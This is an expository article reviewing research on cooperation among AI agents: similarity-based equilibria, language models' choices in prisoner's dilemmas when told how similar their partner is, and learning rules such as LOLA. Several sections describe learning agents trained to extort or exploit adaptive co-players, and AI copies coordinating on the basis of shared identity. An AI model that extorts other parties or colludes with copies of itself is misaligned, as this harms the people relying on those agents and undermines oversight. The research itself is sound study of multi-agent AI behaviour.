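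The example has many equilibria. Both players can choose the same threshold, anywhere between 0 and 1, or both can always defect. In general, the paper proves that some measure of difference can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least her minimax payoff, as Tennenholtz had shown for programs that read each other's code. But a sensible measure narrows the choice. Suppose the game is symmetric and each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, as in the main example. If the measure treats the players alike, never rates another program as closer than a copy, and gives little information when it is high, then all the equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on give both players the same payoff. Otherwise, the player getting less could submit a copy of the other's program.

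Learning agents have more trouble reaching such an equilibrium. The paper tested pairs of neural networks on a more complicated dilemma, in which mutual cooperation was worth −1 to each and mutual defection −5. The networks took turns learning to respond to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating with similar networks benefits a network only if the other one already does the same, and a random network doesn't. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. Of these pairs, 26 settled into partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after this preparation, but cooperated less as they adapted to each other.

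### Agents that predict themselves

Agents may also work out for themselves how similar they are. The self-predicting agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* can be unsure what they will do until they finish deliberating. Suppose Rowena thinks there is a 60% chance that she and Colin run the same program, and that otherwise their programs are unrelated. She also thinks any program is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If she cooperates, the chance that he does too is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. That is above 5/7, so she cooperates. An agent that leaves itself out of its model of the world can't make this inference, because its beliefs about Colin don't depend on what it is about to do.

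According to the paper, agents might be similar because they have a common origin, as two instances of one AI model do, or because they arrived separately at the same solution to a problem. A preference for simple explanations also favours similarity, because a world with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a world with two different programs. The paper proves that an agent whose prior favours short descriptions will always see some connection between its own behaviour and its environment. That connection may be far too weak to justify cooperation, which in this dilemma requires the agents' choices to match at least 71% of the time.

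The paper contrasts a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's strategy is best given its own beliefs, with an embedded equilibrium, where each strategy is best given how similar the agents actually are. The convergence theorem covers only the subjective kind. It assumes a grain of truth, meaning that each agent gives positive probability to the actual universe, including the agent itself and everyone it deals with. Under this assumption, which holds for agents that share the reflective universal inductor, the agents' forecasts become accurate.

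Agents can forecast each other's actions correctly and still be wrong about how similar they are. Suppose Rowena and Colin play the dilemma repeatedly and consider only the current round. Both always cooperate, each believing that if one defected, the other would too. Every round confirms that the other cooperates, but neither ever defects, so they never test whether the other would defect as well. If their programs are in fact unrelated, Rowena and Colin are in a subjective embedded equilibrium but not an embedded one, because either could get 5 by defecting. Two real copies who think they are unrelated make the opposite mistake. They defect forever, forecast each other correctly, and never learn that they could have had 3 each.

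Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, from 2003, is the main forerunner of these ideas. It is a joint probability distribution over the players' actions in which every action a player might take gives her the highest expected payoff, given what her taking it implies about the others' actions. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 5/14, both defect with probability 5/14, and each mismatch has probability 1/7. Whatever Rowena does, Colin matches her with probability 5/7, so either action gives her the same expected payoff, 15/7. This distribution is not a correlated equilibrium. If a mediator drew from it and told Rowena to cooperate, she could gain by defecting, because Colin's instructions would stay the same.

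Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are also dependency equilibria, given suitable beliefs about the action that nobody takes. So cooperation can be rational under this concept, but it is not guaranteed. Spohn argued that ideally rational players should accept this kind of reasoning, but causal theorists reject this view.

### False similarity

If Rowena cooperates because she wrongly thinks Colin is similar, he can defect and get 5 while she gets nothing. An exact copy of Rowena can't exploit her, because if it defected, she would defect too. It could do so only if something first made the two different, such as separate training or different instructions.

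Suppose a share f of the agents that look like Rowena are impostors that always defect, and the rest are copies of her. If she cooperates, she gets 3 from a copy and 0 from an impostor, or 3(1 − f) on average. If she defects, so do her copies, and she gets 1 from everyone. She should cooperate as long as fewer than two-thirds of the agents are impostors. But an impostor gets 5 from each copy and 1 from each other impostor, or 5 − 4f on average, which is always more than a copy gets. If successful agents spread, the impostors multiply until they reach two-thirds of the population, and then the copies stop cooperating too.

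Repeated play offers some protection. In the earlier example, Rowena thought there was a 60% chance that she and Colin ran the same program. If the program is deterministic and both players have the same information, a single mismatch proves that they don't. She then expects him to match her only half the time, and defects. Colin gains 2 in one round but loses 2 in every later round compared with continued cooperation.

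A measure of difference protects the players only if it detects the changes that matter. In the threshold example, Rowena can't make her program less cooperative without making it look less like Colin's. If she could change it after the measurement, she would get 4 and he would get nothing. Programs that read each other's code have the same weakness.

### Language models with and without information about similarity

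Recent language models usually defect when they know nothing about the other player. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a prisoner's dilemma, a traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. In the one-shot versions, the recent models defected throughout, whatever their size and whether or not they reasoned before answering, and only the older GPT-4o sometimes cooperated. The average score was 0.072 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation). *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde) reports that the score fell to 0.021 in a simulated population where models with higher payoffs became more common.

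CoopEval also tested models under rules that gave them a selfish reason to cooperate. Under mediation, players can let a third party choose for them. Under contracting, they can agree on payments that depend on what each player does.

| Rules | Average score | Score after selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repeated game | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
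| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*. Their agents, built on large pretrained models, consistently converged to stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. Meulemans and colleagues say this happened because each agent inferred that its partner behaved as it did, and so took its own decision to cooperate as a sign that the partner would too.

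The two sets of agents had very different information. In CoopEval's one-shot games, a model knew the payoffs but nothing about its partner. In the experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, each agent could see complete records of both agents' earlier games, played either against each other or against the same preset opponents. An evidential reasoner might well defect if it had no sign that its partner was similar, so both results are compatible with evidential reasoning.

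Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this explanation directly in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. They added a short passage to the prompt for CoopEval's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, giving the similarity between the model's decision-making and the other agent's as a percentage. They tested each of nine models ten times at every similarity score from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

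| Model | No mention of similarity | Effect of the similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Rises from no cooperation at 0% to full cooperation, reached between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never above that |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects | Always defects |
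| GPT-4o | Randomises | Cooperation rises slowly |

Information about similarity was enough to switch six of the nine models from consistent defection to consistent cooperation, with the payoffs unchanged and no future rounds. This probably explains much of the difference between the two earlier results. The result doesn't show how much of the cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues found came from planning, since their agents had both more information and a different way of choosing.

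Records of earlier play can also encourage cooperation for other reasons. CoopEval's models cooperated much more in repeated games, where tit-for-tat and similar strategies make cooperation worthwhile. The records of play against preset opponents are a cleaner test, because partners who have never met have no earlier cooperation to return. Fairness is another possible explanation. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied models that shared network resources or competed as firms. Over several rounds the models tended to cooperate instead of converging to a Nash equilibrium, and their written reasoning relied heavily on fairness.

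Fairness explains the one-shot results less well. Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the written reasoning. Self-interest was prominent at every similarity score, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. The argument that similar players will reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of answers. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect why a model chose as it did, but the models also responded to the payoffs as this argument predicts.

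### What "60% similar" means

A similarity score can mean different things. In CoopEval's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while a lone cooperator gets 0. If a score of s means that the other agent makes the same choice with probability s and the opposite choice otherwise, the expected payoff is 2s for cooperating and 3 − 2s for defecting, so cooperating is better only if s exceeds 75%. Kundu and colleagues instead assume that when an agent considers changing its strategy, a similar agent makes the same change with probability b and otherwise keeps its current strategy. A b-similarity equilibrium is a strategy that all the agents use and that none would want to change under this assumption.

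In this dilemma, each player loses 1 if both switch from cooperation to defection, while a player who switches alone gains 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when b is at least one half. When b is 0, the definition is the same as that of a symmetric Nash equilibrium, and when b is 1, the players must choose whichever shared strategy is best for them all. In the earlier version of Chicken, where a crash is worth 0 to each driver, both drivers always swerving is an equilibrium when b is at least one half, although it is not an equilibrium in ordinary game theory.

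For values of b between 0 and 1, some games have no such equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues give a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 2 points, a draw 1 and a loss −2. If both players choose at random, each expects one-third of a point. Either would rather switch to always playing rock, because the other might switch too, which would make draws more common. But if both always play rock, each would rather switch to paper, which scores 2 − b on average instead of 1.

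The models' behaviour fits this theory fairly well. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefits of cooperation so that the predicted threshold fell to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once scores reached 10% to 30%. With more reasoning, Gemini's switch from defection to cooperation became sharper and moved close to the predicted 50%. Claude Haiku's written reasoning probably explains its odd peak at 80%. In one answer it valued cooperation at 1.6 and defection at 1.4, which assumes that an agent that doesn't match its choice does the opposite. At 100% it argued that both players would recognise defection as the dominant action. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned the same way.

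That argument is consistent. Copies that reason causally defect, and each correctly predicts that the other will, so their similarity helps them predict each other but not cooperate. This may change as models improve. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory.

The theory failed in the three-player public goods game, where it again predicts a threshold of 50%. Gemini still cooperated at high rates at similarity scores of 60% and above, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. The wording of the prompt also mattered. For example, Gemma defected when the prompt described the agents as 40% different instead of 60% similar, and cooperated only when the difference was 0%.

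### Correlation, identity and internal similarity

A model might cooperate with a copy out of something like loyalty, or because it treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos) separated these explanations in a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the other's choices were correlated with their own. Their cooperation therefore came from an inference about behaviour, as evidential reasoning requires, rather than from self-recognition. But the model families differed a great deal, and some responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational, so two models that both reason evidentially may still cooperate in different situations.

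*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared models' internal representations instead of their choices. Across 276 pairs of models and eight games, pairs with more similar representations cooperated more but produced less novel and creative results. The effect remained after the study controlled for model size and differences in performance. It was strongest when similarity was measured in the networks' early layers, which suggests that a shared understanding of words and concepts matters more than a shared way of making decisions. Similar models could therefore cooperate more because they communicate better, without treating their own choices as evidence of what the other will do.

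### Scores that measure nothing

An evidential reasoner should ignore a similarity score that doesn't help predict how the other agent will choose. To test whether models do this, Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from one of ten sources, including tests of decision theory, moral judgement and personality, as well as random die rolls and coin tosses. The source made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score reached 100%. Some models also cooperated when the prompt said that a score existed but was unavailable. People can be swayed just as easily, and tend to be more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

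Kundu and colleagues then had the five models play one another using scores from real tests. Some scores measured how often two models gave the same answers. For others, each model read its partner's answers and explanations and judged how similar they were to its own thinking. The table shows the average payoffs, where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and 2 the payoff for mutual cooperation.

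| Test | Payoff with measured similarity | Payoff with similarity judged by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral judgement | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Very hard academic questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

On the academic questions, the models gave very different answers but still judged one another to be similar. This overconfidence raised their average payoff because most of them shared it. But one of the five, GPT-5.4 mini, had defected at every similarity score in the earlier tests. The highest average payoff in the experiment was 1.8, when the models judged similarity from explanations of answers to the personality test. Four models that always cooperate and a fifth that always defects would produce exactly this average. In games between different models, the defector would then average 3 and the other four 1.5 each, so selection for higher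 payoffs would favour the model that ignored similarity.

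## Learning agents that shape each other's learning

An agent that always cooperates with strangers is easy to exploit, but the way others treat a learning agent now affects how it will treat them later. Ordinary learning agents don't account for this effect. When two of them play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they usually end up defecting, even though the game has cooperative equilibria, such as both playing tit-for-tat.

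### Why independent learners defect

Suppose Rowena and Colin are both reinforcement learners, so each becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought more reward, and both start by choosing at random. Rowena averages 1.5 when she cooperates and 3 when she defects, so she gives up 1.5 in the current round by cooperating. Colin's cooperation in the next round would add 3.5 to her reward on average, so cooperating could still be worthwhile, but only if he were at least 43 percentage points more likely to cooperate after she cooperated than after she defected. A player who chooses at random doesn't respond to her actions, so she learns to defect, and so does he. Once both always defect, neither can gain by being the only one to cooperate.

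In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 pairs of learning agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Each agent remembered only the previous round, so five probabilities described its whole strategy: the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. The pairs averaged −1.98 per round because each agent treated the other as a fixed part of its environment. A shortage of data wasn't the cause, since the agents could calculate exactly how each small change in strategy would affect their payoffs.

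### Learning with the other's learning in mind

The paper's alternative is called LOLA, after its title. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define Rowena's and Colin's strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An independent learner, or "naive learner", moves uphill on her own payoff:

change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁ is the slope with respect to θ₁ and δ is the size of the step. A LOLA agent instead considers what she will get after Colin has taken a naive step of his own, η∇₂V₂. This adds a term:

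change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how her payoff depends on his strategy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how her strategy affects the direction in which he learns. Together they push her towards strategies that lead him to learn behaviour that raises her payoff.

Matching pennies is a simple example. Let x and y be the amounts by which Rowena's and Colin's probabilities of heads exceed one half. Her expected payoff is ½ + 2xy and his is ½ − 2xy. If both are naive, x changes in proportion to 2y and y in proportion to −2x, so they circle the equilibrium. LOLA adds −4ηx to her change and −4ηy to his, which pulls both probabilities back towards one half. Rowena now takes into account that if she leans towards heads, Colin will learn to show tails. In the repeated game, LOLA agents played the equilibrium strategy 98.8% of the time by the end of training, and naive learners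 never did. Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result doesn't apply, because LOLA uses the other player's payoffs and so isn't uncoupled.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the extra term pushes each agent to make its cooperation depend on the other's, because this changes what the other learns. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and had an average payoff of −1.06. Foerster and colleagues also compared three learning rules, including a second-order LOLA that assumes its opponent uses ordinary LOLA. The table shows Rowena's average payoff per round.

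| Rowena's rule | Colin is naive | Colin uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

LOLA does best of the three rules against either opponent, so two LOLA agents are in equilibrium if no other rules are available. Foerster and colleagues expected that a wider search might find a way to exploit LOLA. The rule also requires a lot of information about the opponent. In the coin game, where taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player, LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour.

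### When both players use LOLA

If Rowena and Colin both use LOLA, each mispredicts the other's next step, because each assumes the other is naive. If they both use second-order LOLA, each wrongly assumes the other uses first-order LOLA, so the same problem recurs one level up, as in level-k reasoning.

A game called Tandem shows the harm this can do. Rowena picks a number x and Colin a number y. Her loss is (x + y)² − 2x and his is (x + y)² − 2y, so each wants their own number to be high but the total to be low. Naive learners stop when the total reaches 1. Suppose instead that both use LOLA and each expects the other to learn with a step size of 0.1. Rowena expects Colin to lower his number if she raises hers, so she raises it further, and he does the same. They stop at a total of 1.31. If their numbers are equal, each loses 0.41, whereas two naive learners with equal numbers would lose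 nothing. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces the problem to LOLA agents pushing ahead on the assumption that the opponent will respond.

Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, tested whether correct assumptions would solve it. They call two learning rules f₁ and f₂ consistent if each shapes the step that the other will really take:

f₁ = −α ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = −α ∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

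where L₁ and L₂ are the players' losses and α is the step size. This is a fixed point again, but of learning rules instead of strategies. One way to look for it is to keep raising the order of LOLA. If the rules converge, their limit is consistent, but they may not. In Tandem with α equal to 1, the predicted steps roughly double with each order. Willi and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to satisfy both equations directly.

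Letcher, one of the paper's authors, had suggested in earlier work that LOLA agents overreach because they are inconsistent. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent players can overreach too. In Tandem with a step size of 0.1, players using one consistent pair of rules stop at a total of 1.17 with a loss of 0.20 each, so correct predictions remove only about half the damage. A game can also have several consistent pairs of rules.

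Consistency did help in other games. In Chicken with large step sizes, agents using the original version of LOLA crashed, while agents using the consistent rules swerved, as did agents using a version of LOLA that calculates the effect of the opponent's step exactly instead of approximating it. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents using the consistent rules still defected against each other when α was 0.03, even though each was right about how the other learns. When α was 1, they learned a noisy strategy resembling tit-for-tat, with a total payoff close to the best possible.

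### Extortion

Shaping can also be one-sided. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that guarantee a player a larger share of the gains whatever the other does. With the usual payoffs, where mutual defection gives each player 1, Rowena can enforce

her average − 1 = χ × (Colin's average − 1)

for any χ of 1 or more. When χ is above 1, this is extortion. One strategy with χ equal to 3 is:

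| Previous round | Chance that Rowena cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only Rowena cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only Colin cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If Colin always defects, they soon get stuck in mutual defection and average 1 each. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in seven rounds out of 11, which gives him 1.91 and her 3.73. Whatever he does, he can raise his own payoff only by raising hers three times as much.

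An adaptive learner gives in because increasing his own payoff leads him towards full cooperation. Press and Dyson simulated ten such learners against a strategy with χ equal to 5, and all ten ended up giving Rowena the most she could get, but they didn't prove that this always happens. A longer memory wouldn't help Colin. He might do better if he thought Rowena could change her strategy, since he could then refuse to cooperate until she offered a fairer share. But if she has fixed her strategy and is no longer watching, refusing only lowers his payoff, so she benefits from being unable to respond, as HawkBot does in Chicken.

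Extortion works badly when both players use it. If both set χ to 3, each player's gain above 1 must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that a successful extortion strategy therefore does worse as it spreads. According to *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), strategies that forgive some defections do much better in all but the smallest populations.

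Two extortioners who keep learning can come to cooperate. Each gets 1 against the other but could get up to 1.91 by cooperating more, so each is teaching the other to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found this effect in agents that could watch a co-player learn over many successive games. These "learning-aware" agents became extortioners when trained against naive learners. When two of the extortioners then trained against each other, they became cooperative.

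Groups of learning-aware agents came to cooperate when they also included naive learners, but otherwise stayed in mutual defection. Extortion earned more reward than defection against naive learners, and cooperation earned more than extortion against other extortioners. Meulemans and colleagues think LOLA works for a similar reason. A LOLA agent that looks only a few steps ahead simulates its opponent as a naive learner, but the simulated opponent still resembles the real one, so both incentives affect what the agent learns. Agents that looked 20 steps ahead learned to extort naive learners and did badly against each other.

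### Inferring the co-player during the game

That method still divides agents into naive learners and learning-aware ones. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), from the same group at Google, showed that one agent can be both. Its agents played a prisoner's dilemma of exactly 100 rounds. Each player scored 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector scored 2 and the other player lost 1.

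Each agent was a small neural network that could use the whole record of the current game. It played half its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, defined by five randomly chosen probabilities like those in Foerster and colleagues' experiment. The agent had to infer which kind of opponent it faced from the opponent's moves.

Weis and colleagues used two training methods. The first was A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the second, the network learned to predict how games unfold, including its own moves. It then simulated 15 rounds ahead and shifted its choices towards actions with better predicted results. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other across ten training runs.

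To find out why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into stages. They first trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. The agent learned to identify its opponent and switch to a best response within a single game, without further changes to its network. This is called in-context learning, and it makes the agent the kind of adaptive learner that Press and Dyson's strategies exploit.

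They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned extortion. The frozen agent still adapted to whatever gave it the highest payoff, so the newcomer could make unfair cooperation its best option. The newcomer averaged about 1.25 when trained with A2C, more than the 1 it would have got from mutual cooperation. The prediction-based newcomer took the larger share too, but it averaged only about 0.9 and would have got more from mutual cooperation.

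Finally, they let two extortioners train against each other. Within each game, each agent got the other to cooperate more, and training then reinforced the change. The prediction-based agents became cooperative. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they returned to mutual defection.

The full experiment combines all these pressures. Partway through training, the agents tried to extort each other early in a game and then became more cooperative. But they often defected once they recognised that an opponent was playing a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat.

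Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection. In one, Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, so agents had no reason to learn how to adapt during a game. In the other, they kept the fixed strategies but told each agent at the start whether its opponent was another learner or a specific fixed strategy. The agent could then choose its response without watching its opponent, so the opponent had little chance to shape it. Extra information had the opposite effect in the games between programs, where it allowed cooperation, probably because a program's code shows how it will respond to its opponent, while the label "learner" doesn't.

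### How stable is this cooperation?

The result depends on the training mix, but we don't know how sensitively. Weis and colleagues compared a mix that was half fixed strategies with one that had none, so the smallest share of fixed strategies that would work could be anywhere in between. Independent developers would also have little reason to coordinate on a suitable mix.

Weis and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, their prediction-based method has an equilibrium at which no small change to an agent's network would improve its predictions. This equilibrium may not be cooperative. Even if the predictions are perfect, the proof guarantees only a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which agents may be wrong about moves they never make.

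New co-players are a more serious problem. The agents cooperate because they adapt, but adapting also made the frozen agent easy to extort. If a developer stopped training these agents and released them, someone else could probably train a new agent to extort them. Weis and colleagues don't report testing this. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), agents trained to share resources fairly became robust to free-riders when they trained against opponents that learned to exploit them, but training against static opponents wasn't enough.

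Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, combine both ideas. Their system discovers a learning rule by training against copies of itself, naive learners and opponents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. It then trains for six rounds against agents built to exploit it. It had the best average score in a tournament of shaping methods across five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken, although it saw only its own experience and some rivals could read their opponents' strategies.

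This supports training on varied opponents, but it doesn't replicate Weis and colleagues' experiment, and nobody seems to have published a replication yet. The discovered rule changes an agent's strategy only between matches. When copies trained together, Lee and colleagues credited each with the average of both payoffs, so self-interest alone doesn't explain why the copies cooperate.

Mistakes could also end the cooperation. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studied agents that sometimes make a move they didn't intend. When both agents try to infer each other's intentions, one may mistake an accident for hostility and retaliate. The other correctly infers that the retaliation was hostile and retaliates too, which can lead to lasting conflict. If the partner instead plays tit-for-tat, which doesn't involve inferring intentions, the pair returns to cooperation. Two agents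 that infer each other's intentions well may therefore be less stable together than one such agent with a simple partner.

Better agents might also anticipate the end of the game. Every game in the experiment lasted 100 rounds, so an agent that kept count would have the usual reason to defect when the end is known. Weis and colleagues think their networks are small enough to treat 100 rounds as endless, but a larger network might not. They also tested only the two-player prisoner's dilemma. The 2024 method had also worked in a second game, where two players pick apples and share the job of cleaning a river. Larger groups may be harder because each agent has less influence on what the others learn. In a donation game with ten agents, *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) found that a reputation-based method did much better than LOLA.

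Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could make large AI models cooperative, because these models already learn in context and train on varied data. So far, language models' cooperation seems to have other causes. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that Anthropic's leading models cooperated more than half the time even in the final round, when there was no future behaviour left to shape, whereas people typically do so 10% to 20% of the time. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that defected because it recognised the prisoner's dilemma by name, not because of the payoffs.
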